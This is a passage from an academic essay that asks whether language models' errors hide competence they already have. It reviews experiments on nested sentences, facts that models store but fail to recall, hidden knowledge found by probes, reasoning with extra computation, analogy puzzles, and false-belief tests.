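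Ziv and colleagues, including Katzir, develop the objection in a 2026 paper. They point out that limited working memory explains facts about people that a rule of grammar would not. Nested clauses feel hard, whereas "John ate apple the" sounds wrong. The difficulty increases with each layer and depends on details such as whether the innermost noun is a pronoun. They see no reason to think that more or less time and working memory would change how language models handle nested clauses or agreement. If they are right, a model has nothing that corresponds to the human distinction between competence and performance.

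Researchers can test this on models with thinking by giving the same model more time. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 sentences with clauses nested one to six deep and 9,720 questions about them. Half the sentences describe unlikely events, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", so knowing how things usually behave doesn't help. The table gives the percentage of questions about the unlikely sentences that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered correctly.

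| Questions | One layer, no thinking | One layer, thinking | Six layers, no thinking | Six layers, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.4 | 99.2 | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Medium | 95.0 | 82.5 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| Hard | 51.2 | 58.3 | 15.6 | 60.8 |

The easy questions ask what something in the sentence did, or what acted on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on these questions falls by 52 points from one layer to six without thinking, but by 7 points with thinking. A person given a pencil would presumably improve in much the same way. The comparison is fairly clean because thinking is a setting on the same model. It is less clean for DeepSeek because Madhusudan and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, which had further training in reasoning and may have learned something new from it.

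Reducing a language model's memory also changes its behavior. Hu and Levy cite Hahn and colleagues (2022), who degraded a model's record of the preceding words and found that it then reproduced human behavior on complicated nested sentences.

A defender of the objection could reply that thinking adds text to the prompt, so the network processes a different input and each pass through it is the same as before. That is true, but a person's pencil notes are also new input, and nobody concludes that she learned grammar from them. Millière and Rathkopf also describe evidence that doesn't involve extra text. An experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it produces a token filled a gap in a sentence wrongly with few repetitions and correctly with more. So Katzir's claim seems right about a single pass through an ordinary network, but wrong about a model that can take more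 steps.

Even with thinking, Claude missed about 40 percent of the hard questions at six layers of nesting, and Madhusudan and colleagues infer that models have basic limits in processing sentence structure. But nesting is evidently not the only difficulty. The hard questions ask what chain of events led to something or followed from it, and without thinking Claude got only about half of them right even with a single layer.

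Some of the thinking also shows models relying on plausibility. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided that a bicycle "cycled around" something because that made sense, although the structure of the sentence called for "orbited". Knowledge about bicycles could have interfered and overridden a correct analysis of the sentence, or the model could have never had a correct analysis and guessed from the meanings of the words. We cannot tell from the written thinking which happened.

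Models may not share the human limit. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews experiments on agreement in increasingly complex sentences and concludes that language models do better than people. Ziv and colleagues could fairly say that such a model is a poor theory of human language use, since people find these sentences hard. But a model without human limits could still have limits of its own that hide what it can do.

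### Looking inside the network

A single network might still contain parts that could play the roles of competence and performance. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares an internal representation to a map. Someone who lines up her map of Toronto the wrong way with her compass will get lost every time, even though the map is accurate. Similarly, a network might correctly encode that "keys" is plural but use that information wrongly when it chooses the verb. This execution failure could happen every time.

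Millière thinks cases like this are closer to the linguists' distinction than the gap between probabilities and prompted answers is. In the two kinds he mentions, researchers either alter a network's internal activity and find that it represented a grammatical feature wrongly on a particular occasion, or find several circuits competing to determine the output. Either finding may show that a model can represent the feature or carry out the computation even though its behavior doesn't always reflect this.

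Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, turn this idea into a measurement. For example, a competent model should choose between "the chicken crosses the road" and "the chickens cross the road" by using the subject's number and ignoring any phrase inserted after the subject. Davies and colleagues change a model's internal representation of a property, see how its prediction changes, and compare the result with what the structure of the task requires. Their competence score is the average agreement between the two, from 0 to 1. They tried the method on two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, using 14 kinds of relation between words, such as a laser being a kind of device.

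This method needs no ideal conditions, but the researcher must change one property inside the network without damaging others, which is difficult. The researcher also has to decide beforehand which properties a competent system would use, so a model that solved the task in an unexpected way could get a low score even if it handled every sentence correctly.

### Can anyone specify ideal conditions without naming the answer?

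If ideal conditions are those under which a model gives the right answer, then every model has every competence, because someone can always put the answer in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's check rules out that trick, but not a prompt that teaches the model the skill. Suppose a long prompt explains how to add two numbers and includes worked examples. The model might then pass the check, because its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when the wording changes. Passing would not show whether the model could add before it read the prompt.

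More thinking seems to be a better candidate, since a researcher can set the amount without knowing any answers. But in the table, thinking lowered Claude's score on medium questions about one-layer sentences from 95.0 to 82.5 percent. Some of these questions require counting the people or things in the sentence, and Madhusudan and colleagues found cases in which Claude and DeepSeek reached the right number but rejected it after further reasoning. The drop is 15 questions out of 120, and the thinking models answered each question only once, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, thinking is apparently not ideal for everything. A researcher who credited the model with the higher score for each type of question would be using "ideal" to mean "successful".

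*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) does not use the word "competence". It defines a model's capability on a problem by the probability that the model solves it within a fixed computing budget. If the probability is practically zero, the problem is out of reach. If it is above a chosen threshold, the model can solve the problem reliably, and in between its success varies a lot from one attempt to the next. These conditions do not refer to particular answers, and anyone can repeat the measurement. However, the capability depends on the budget, so Claude would have one capability with thinking and another without it. The definition describes performance under stated conditions, measured over many attempts. That is enough to predict what a model will do, but it does not identify a competence that stays the same when the budget changes.

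A researcher who wants to measure that kind of competence can choose the conditions using one set of questions and then apply them unchanged to a new set, so that she can't pick the better score each time. The conditions also shouldn't supply the answers. For example, she could let the model think for longer, but she shouldn't show it a list of bands that includes Oasis when Oasis is the answer.

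## Do models store facts that they fail to state?

Factual questions are a good way to test performance explanations. For example, the question of where Oasis first played has one short answer, which probably appeared in the model's training data. A wrong answer could be a retrieval failure, where the model stored the fact but doesn't produce it when asked, or ignorance, where it never stored the fact. A trivia test marks both as wrong, so researchers need evidence of what a model has stored other than its answer to the question.

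### The reversal curse

The reversal curse first looked like a failure of learning. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained language models further on sentences about invented celebrities. GPT-4 had made up the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so the models could not have seen the pairs anywhere else. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. The models did not generalize from one order to the other. The right completion of a reversed sentence was no more probable than random words, as Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*.

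This is hard to explain as a retrieval failure, because if the model had stored the name with the description, the name's probability should be at least slightly raised. But real facts, unlike invented ones, tend to appear in many documents and in both orders. A web page about the Boardwalk may well mention the club before Oasis. The experiment shows that learning a sentence in one order does not automatically teach a model the reverse, but it does not explain why a model fails on a real fact.

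### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon and colleagues took real facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, because developers very probably train their models on Wikipedia. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the facts, wrote the questions and searched the web for rival answers. After filtering and a manual check, 2,150 facts remained.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The researchers tested whether a model has stored this by giving it the article up to the words "along with bassist" and asking it to continue, and by giving it the same passage with a question at the end. They tested whether the model can use the fact by removing the passage and asking four questions. The answer to two of them is the bassist, and the answer to the other two is the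 band. In each pair, one question is close to the article's wording and the other is in conversational English.

For each test, the model's grade is the share of right answers among its eight responses, leaving out any that are too vague to mark:

grade = right / (right + wrong)

A model passes a test if its grade is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests that include the passage.
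- A model knows a fact if it passes all four questions without the passage.

The first definition requires at least one success because one success is good evidence that the weights hold the fact. A failure is weak evidence, since the model may have continued the sentence in some other way. The second definition requires success on all the questions because someone who knows who formed Love and Money should be able to say so however the question is worded. The researchers did not allow thinking in the encoding tests, since a model that thinks can work out an answer it never stored. They ran the knowledge tests both with and without thinking.

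The table gives the percentage of facts in each category for four of the 13 models, all of which come from OpenAI or Google.

| Model | Not encoded or known | Encoded but not known, even with thinking | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Not encoded but known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
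| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent (26 to 34 by another count in the same paper). In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly. For GPT-5, it recovered 64 percent (21.5 of 33.7 percentage points).

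The smallest Gemma model mostly fails because it never stored the facts. The largest stored far more of them, but the share of facts encoded but not recalled was also higher, at 32 percent compared with 13 percent for the smallest. Retrieval failure is therefore a poor default explanation when a very small model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, but a much better one when a large model does.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, however. Suppose a model passed each test nine times in ten, with or without the passage, and that its passes were independent. It would encode 99 percent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66 percent (0.9⁴), even though the passage made no difference. The passes are surely not independent, because a model that answers one version of a question usually answers the other, so the real effect is smaller. But the difference between Gemini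 3 Pro's 98 percent encoded and 72 percent known still does not measure retrieval failure alone. Calderon and colleagues did check that the pass mark of 0.5 was not responsible, and even with a pass mark of 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Comparing groups of facts on the same tests avoids this problem. One such comparison is between facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones without thinking. Thinking helped more with the rare facts and narrowed this gap from 21 points to 12.5.

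Calderon and colleagues show that the strongest models stored nearly all of the obscure facts in their study, although many researchers had taken errors about such facts as a sign that models lack the capacity to store them. But a fact that the model encountered only a few times should leave a weak trace, and a hundred words of the original article may be enough for the model to recall it. The rare facts are therefore as good an example of weak belief as of blocked belief.

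Reverse questions, which ask for what the article mentions first, are also harder. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when questions followed the article's order and 74 percent when they reversed it. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Because the encoding tests have the same answers as the direct questions, choosing only encoded facts could have favored the direct questions. But the gap remained when the researchers included all the facts, and also when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

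They then made every question multiple choice, with four options. The right option appeared in each position equally often, so a model could not pass by always choosing the same letter. Reverse questions in this format were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

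That conclusion goes further than the evidence. When the list includes Oasis, the model can start from each band and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. A model with only a one-way link from "Oasis" to "Boardwalk" could therefore pass. Its success would show that it had stored the fact in some form, but not that the club's name alone could ever lead it to the band. If the link from the club to the band is missing, the model would have to learn it to fix the error, whereas an obstacle to recall could be removed.

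Rewording alone made no detectable difference to overall success rates. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions close to the article's wording and conversational versions, and none showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Models can still answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. If a model gets some facts right only in the formal wording and about as many others only in the conversational one, the two success rates will be about the same.

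### Right answers that never come out

Passages and questions both test a model's outputs. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared outputs with the activity inside the network. The study drew on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and on the tip-of-the-tongue state.

Their measure of knowledge starts from a list of candidate answers to a question. They take every pair that consists of a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and count how often the right answer gets the higher score:

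K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use the network's activations. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, and used its output as the internal score. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

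One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability of generating them put the right one first in three pairs, so K was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true ordered five pairs correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

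Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, drawing 1,000 answers per question from each model. The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and type of question. The relative difference averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9 percent of all questions. The share fell to 7.2 percent when they counted only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 0.01. In these cases the model seems to recognize an answer that it almost never produces.

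They had the probe rank all the candidate answers to each question, because a probe that labels single answers as true or false may only detect how uncertain the model is. Ranking is more likely to require knowledge of the fact. They also kept questions that overlapped with the test out of the training set.

Even so, the 9 percent needs to be compared with chance. A probe that ranked answers at random would put the right one first one time in five if the list had four wrong answers and one right one, and less often if the list were longer. Most lists are presumably much longer, since the questions ask for things like a person's spouse or a book's author, and the wrong guesses could be almost any name. The result is more impressive the longer the lists were.

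An answer can also rank first with a low score. The probe gave "Volvo" only 0.080, barely ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065. The model's hidden preference for the right answer could therefore be slight, whereas premise 3 of the performance explanation requires a belief strong enough to produce the answer if nothing interferes.

*Inside-Out* gives good evidence that the network contains information about the right answer, but weaker evidence that the model believes the answer and cannot say it. Researchers built the probe, and the model does not use it when it answers. Information can be present in a network without influencing what the network does, and on most accounts a belief must have some influence.

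### Supplying the first token

People in a tip-of-the-tongue state often find the word when they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave a similar cue to 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion weights. They started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model finish it. Their main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

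On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and more than 40 percent in every model except the three least accurate. It also made some correct answers wrong, though only 4 percent of them for Llama 3.1 70B. The gain depends on the token being the right one. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models tested. Starting the reply with "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference.

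The cue may give the answer away. Sok and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P can guess Paris without knowing anything about those Games. Tokens are usually longer than one letter, averaging three to four characters in the English answers.

They designed a control, which they call the crossed cue, to separate recognizing an answer from guessing it. It uses only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's most probable tokens, those that together make up 95 percent of the probability. The cue adds the most information in these cases.

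1. A language model sorts the questions by type of answer, such as person, place or date.
2. The researchers pair questions of the same type. Within a pair, they match the right and wrong first tokens as closely as they can for how probable the model finds them.
3. Each question gets its own first token on one run and its partner's on another. Every token is then right for one question and wrong for the other, which cancels out quirks of particular tokens. "Leon", for example, is likely to continue with "ardo" whatever the question is.
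4. The researchers measure how confidently the model continues, using the average spread of its next-token probabilities. A narrow spread means high confidence.

All four models in this control continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one on most questions, from 60 percent for Gemma 3 12B to 67 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. If the cue only narrowed the possibilities, the share should be about 50 percent. Giving up the original answer was not itself a sign of recognition, since Llama 3.1 8B did this for 74 percent of questions after the right cue and 78 percent after the wrong one.

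These percentages are well above chance, but guessing could account for much of them. If a model always continues the right token more confidently when it has stored the fact, and does so half the time when it has not, then 60 to 67 percent would mean that it had stored the fact for only 20 to 33 percent of these questions. This estimate is crude, since a stored fact need not always produce higher confidence, but it suggests that many of the errors that a cue corrects in this group are not retrieval failures.

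The control also leaves one kind of leak open, because it matches the two tokens for probability but not the completed answers for how well they suit the question. The right token leads to at least one city that hosted the Olympics, whereas the partner's token may lead only to cities that are unlikely to have done so. A model that stored which cities were likely hosts, but not which city hosted in 1900, would also continue the right token more confidently. Sok and colleagues partly address this with Llama 3.1 8B. The preference remained when they kept only pairs in which the wrong cue had still produced the right kind of answer, though such an answer can still be implausible.

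Their other results suggest that the right answer often competes with a stronger wrong one. The cue corrected about 66 percent of errors when the right token was the model's second to fifth choice, but only 30 percent when it ranked below the thousandth. The researchers also had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each letter and digit, and used the model's probabilities to choose among the completed answers. The 36 answers included a right one for 64 percent of the questions, but this method raised accuracy only from 50.0 to 52.2 percent. When the model had originally started with the wrong letter, it usually continued the right letter more confidently than the other alternatives, but it continued the right letter more confidently than its original choice only 40 percent of the time. These results fit a weak belief in the right answer at least as well as a strong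 belief that something keeps the model from stating.

### Does thinking recall facts or infer them?

Sok and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning corrects many of the same errors as the cue. They prompted two Llama models to reason step by step and counted an error as corrected if at least one of 16 attempts was right. In the smaller model, reasoning corrected 77 percent of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all errors. In the larger model, the figures were 62 and 47 percent.

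They treat success with thinking as a sign of encoded knowledge and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues test for encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks might infer the answer. The criterion also requires only one right answer in 16 attempts, which a lucky guess can produce. The overlap shows that the two methods help with the same questions, but not that the model had stored the answers.

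Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking could help a model answer a simple factual question. It could make the answers more varied, so that at least one of eight answers is right more often. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts. A model might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played in the 1990s, and that the Boardwalk is therefore a good guess. Or thinking could help the model find a fact it has stored.

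More varied answers cannot explain the gains in models trained to think, because these models became more consistent and gave a larger share of right answers to the same question. The opposite happened in the three larger Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to think step by step. They gave at least one right answer to more questions, but mostly right answers to fewer.

Inference is harder to exclude as an explanation for the gains. If models were inferring the answers, thinking should also help with facts they have not encoded, but it recovered at most a fifth of those, compared with 40 to 65 percent of encoded facts. However, Calderon and colleagues admit that a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They prefer recall as the simpler explanation, since saying where a band first played does not take several steps of reasoning.

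In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless filler raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the additional computation seems to matter, not just having thinking on. More filler did not always help, and on one set the gains declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

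The filler contains no facts, so the model cannot have inferred the answer from anything it wrote. It could still have combined stored facts internally during the additional computation. Even so, this result is the best evidence that some wrong answers come from too little processing rather than from information missing from the weights.

Filler text never helped as much as real thinking, so Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini had mentioned in its thinking, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as a list with thinking switched off. The list helped more than filler of similar length. For example, with thinking switched off, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given a list of the first nine kings.

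This example fits either explanation. The list might have allowed a simple inference by ruling out nine candidates. It might also have recreated the kind of text in which the tenth name comes next, as the Wikipedia passage does in Calderon's tests, although here the model wrote the context itself. Someone who has memorized the kings in order would also use the earlier names to recall the tenth, and we would not normally deny that she knew who the tenth was.

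Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a search engine to check the facts that Gemini had stated in its thinking. On one set of questions, 41 percent of its answers were right when all these facts were true, and 26 percent when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71 and 32 percent. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The difference was much smaller but remained. Thinking therefore does more than uncover what a model has stored, because the text the model writes can change its answer for better or worse.

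A model that fails to recall a fact even with thinking may still be able to learn to recall it. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that by default, reasoning models do not think as well as they can about factual questions, although they do about mathematics. Training that rewarded correct answers to trivia questions improved their recall. So a model that is better at searching its memory might recall some of the facts that GPT-5 encoded but could not recall even with thinking.

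### Is a stored passage a belief?

A person can recite a Latin prayer without knowing what it means. A model that continues "along with bassist" with "Bobby Paterson" may likewise have stored only a string of words, and it might do just as well with nonsense that appeared often enough in its training text. If so, success on the encoding tests would not support premise 2 of the performance explanation, that the model gives the right completion because it believes the fact.

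Calderon and colleagues describe their test as measuring memorization, so they distinguish encoding from knowledge. Choosing facts that are hard to guess does not rule out memorization, because a model that had memorized the string would still pass.

The objection is weakest when the model can answer some of the questions. Of the facts that the larger models did not know, only 15 to 30 percent failed in both directions. For the rest, the model passed both versions of either the direct or the reverse question without the passage, which it normally could not do if it had stored only a string of words. Facts that the model recovers by thinking are stronger evidence against the objection, because the model then passes all four questions.

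Many of us have to recite part of the alphabet to say which letter comes before R, and it would be odd to say that we don't know. So even if thinking lets the model write out the passage and read the answer off it, as a defender of the objection could reply, the model may still know the fact. The better test is whether the model can use the recited words to answer a question that isn't in the text, and models can do this with recovered facts, at least for reverse questions.

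The objection is strongest for facts that the model encodes but cannot state in either direction, even with thinking. The only evidence that the model has these facts is that it can finish the paragraph, yet these are also the facts for which a retrieval explanation has to account for the most failures.

None of these experiments tests whether a stored fact is connected with the other things a model accepts. Calderon and colleagues vary only the wording and direction of a question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues leave related facts for later work, although they grant that knowing that Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France. For the Oasis pair, one could ask which city the band played its first gig in. If a model completes the passage with "the Boardwalk" and correctly places the Boardwalk in Manchester, but answers Liverpool, it has stored the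 sentence without concluding from it that the gig was in Manchester.

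## Can failures of reasoning be excused in the same way?

If a model names the right club for the first Oasis gig but the wrong city, it has the facts it needs and hasn't combined them. This would be an execution failure, in which a model has the relevant information or method but misapplies it.

Execution failures are harder to establish than retrieval failures. A stored fact usually has one short form, such as the name of a club, so researchers can look for it. They can identify a method, such as a way of adding numbers, only from many answers, and every wrong answer is some evidence that the model lacks it.

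### A shuffled alphabet

If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The natural answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models did at least as well as the average person on several kinds of new analogy puzzles, including ones like this.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) then gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a different order. Suppose the new alphabet begins h q t b x m e k r a. If hqt changes to hqx, then mek should change to mea, because a comes two places after k. The models did worse on these puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

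Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting. To get from k to a, a model has to find k in the list and move along it, and models could not reliably keep track of positions by themselves. GPT-4 could solve the shuffled puzzles when it could write and run code to do the counting. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* agrees with Webb and colleagues and treats counting as an auxiliary factor. People also have to keep track of positions, but this is easy when they can look back at the printed alphabet.

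Webb's original result shows that models can solve these puzzles when the alphabet is familiar. A model has seen the ordinary alphabet so often that it may not need to count to get from O to Q. Lewis and Mitchell's result shows that the success depended on this familiarity, but it leaves open whether the models failed to find the rule or found it and could not carry it out. The result with code favors the second possibility, since a model that writes a correct program for the puzzle must have worked out the rule.

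However, the code also did something the model could not do reliably without it. The model already had the competence in question if that means seeing that two changes follow the same rule, but not if it means solving letter puzzles in any alphabet without help. Lewis and Mitchell's word "general" suggests something closer to the second meaning.

A researcher could check the counting explanation by removing the analogy and just asking which letter comes two places after k in the new alphabet. If a model gets this wrong about as often as it gets the puzzles wrong, trouble with counting probably explains the drop. If it reliably gets this right and still fails the puzzles, the drop has another cause.

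### Too few steps

Moving along a list takes several steps. In theoretical work, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) show that many problems with sequential steps cannot be solved by a transformer, the standard type of language model, in a single pass through the network. Thinking before answering gives the model more passes, but the added text might contain new information that changes the answer.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model, Huginn, that avoids this complication. It can repeat part of its internal computation as many times as the researcher chooses before it produces a token. One test sentence is about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. The question is whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. Huginn gave "jars" the higher probability after only a few repetitions, but switched to the correct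 answer, "glow sticks", after more.

The weights and the prompt stayed the same, so Huginn could not have learned anything between the wrong answer and the right one. A single sentence with two possible answers is weak evidence, since any change to the computation might flip the choice. But Huginn's scores on whole sets of reasoning problems also rose with the number of repetitions, which luck doesn't explain.

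Millière and Rathkopf describe the early error as hiding a competence that the model already had. Huginn does seem to have had the right method, but with few repetitions it had probably not yet worked out what was too big, so it had no correct belief about the glow sticks to express. This differs from the performance explanation for Oasis, in which the model believes the right answer throughout. When a model runs out of steps, we can say at most that it could have reached the right belief.

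### Memorized answers that get in the way

A network can also have a correct method but give wrong answers because another process interferes. The clearest example comes from small transformers that learn modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, where nine plus five is two. Researchers train the network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest.

Nanda and colleagues (2022) found that such a network first memorizes the sums in its training set, which doesn't help it with new ones. It then develops a method that works for every sum, but its answers to new sums stay poor until a later phase of training removes the memorized answers.

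This is better evidence of an execution failure than anything in the letter puzzles, because the researchers identified the method inside the network instead of inferring it from right answers. They could do this because the network was tiny and did only one thing. But the general method gained strength gradually during training, so for part of that time it may have been too weak to determine the answer, rather than fully formed but blocked.

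Fully trained networks can also use several methods for the same task at once, as Zhong and colleagues (2023) found for modular addition. Millière and Rathkopf infer that a cruder method could spoil a better one's answers. It is much harder to find out whether this happens in large language models on ordinary reasoning problems.

But interference should produce particular errors. If a model's knowledge of the ordinary alphabet interferes with the shuffled one, it should tend to change mek to mem, because m comes two places after k in the ordinary order. If the model only loses count, it should give letters close to the right one in the shuffled order, such as r. The wrong answers can therefore help distinguish two performance explanations, either of which would excuse the failure.

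### Correct definitions and wrong applications

The hardest results to excuse come from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks and colleagues. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models did so correctly 94 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, produce its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

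They scored the errors on a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means chance performance. The average was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Guessing whether something is an example gives the right answer half the time, so 0.55 means that the models classified about 28 percent of the items wrongly. This is a lot for models that had just defined the concept, but it is still much better than chance.

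In one example, GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that it did not rhyme.

A performance limit might explain the failure with rhymes, but it would not explain why the models also misapplied concepts from game theory and psychology. A model handles text as tokens and has no direct access to how words sound, so finding a rhyme in a single step may be harder than checking one. GPT-4o correctly judged its own rhyme to be a mistake, which supports this. Excusing the other failures in the same way would require a different obstacle for each kind of concept, or one that affects the use of all of them but not the ability to define them.

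Mancoridis and colleagues offer another explanation. A few questions can show whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and someone who misunderstands a concept will usually define it wrongly too. Exams that ask for definitions rely on this. A language model has been trained on many definitions of every common concept, so it may be able to define a concept well but do nothing else with it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, make a similar point about psychological tests, which support conclusions about people only because of what we already know about how people think.

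If this is right, the correct definition no longer supports the claim that the model had the competence and something blocked its use. The definition is the part of the task that memory could most easily account for. By contrast, a reader who fails on doubly nested clauses succeeds on singly nested ones, which require her to apply the same rule.

The researchers also tested whether models agree with themselves. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate prompt to judge whether what it had produced was an example. The models' inconsistency scores ranged from nearly 0 to 0.64, where 1 means as inconsistent as random answers. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that some models have conflicting internal representations of the same concept. A model that rejects its own bad example has some grasp of the concept, but didn't apply it when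 producing the example. It would be a mistake to treat the model's judgments as showing its real competence and its examples as slips, unless there is some reason to trust the judgments more.

### False beliefs and the word "thinks"

In a standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a green one. Children have to say where Maxi will look. When Tomer Ullman made small changes to stories like this one, language models' scores fell.

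Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, studied one such change. They used 12 stories from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, a 2022 paper in which GPT-3 answered 74.5 percent of questions correctly and people 82.7 percent. Each story has 16 versions. In half, the main character is away when someone moves the object, and in the other half the character sees it happen. Half end with what the character thinks ("John thinks the wine is in the") and half with what the character does ("John goes to get the wine from the"). The versions also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places. The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 open models gave to the two places.

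When the question contained "thinks", models did better if the character's belief was false, but worse if she had seen the move and her belief was true. The table shows this for four sizes of OLMo 2, a fully open family of models, before any post-training. It gives the percentage of answers that name the object's original place, calculated from the accuracy figures that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report. A model that always answered correctly would score 100 when the character was away and 0 when she was present.

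| Billions of weights | "goes", away | "goes", present | "thinks", away | "thinks", present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 23 | 29 | 25 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 56 | 31 |
| 13 | 54 | 10 | 94 | 81 |
| 32 | 83 | 25 | 98 | 65 |

The word "thinks" makes the three larger models more likely to answer with the original place, whether or not the character saw the move. A plausible reason is that people tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they doubt that Bo went, and "Alex knows" when they are sure. A model could learn from this that what someone thinks is usually false.

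Despite this bias, the models may still be able to keep track of what a character has seen. To check, we can hold the verb fixed and measure how much the answers depend on whether the character was there. For the largest model, her absence raises the share of answers naming the original place by 58 points with "goes" and by 33 points with "thinks". So this model does respond to what the character saw, and the verb distorts its answers. The smallest model's answers shift by only 2 points with one verb and 4 with the other, so there is no ability for the verb to mask. Each percentage rests on only 48 questions, so only the large differences are reliable.

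Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the verb's effect by changing a network's internal activity. They recorded this activity in the instruction-trained version of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 and calculated how it differed between "thinks" and "goes" questions. They then applied the difference to questions from a story they had left out of the calculation. Adding it to the activity on "goes" questions improved the answers about false beliefs and worsened those about true beliefs, and subtracting it from the activity on "thinks" questions did the opposite. This is independent evidence for the auxiliary factor, because the researchers changed the answers by manipulating the supposed cause.

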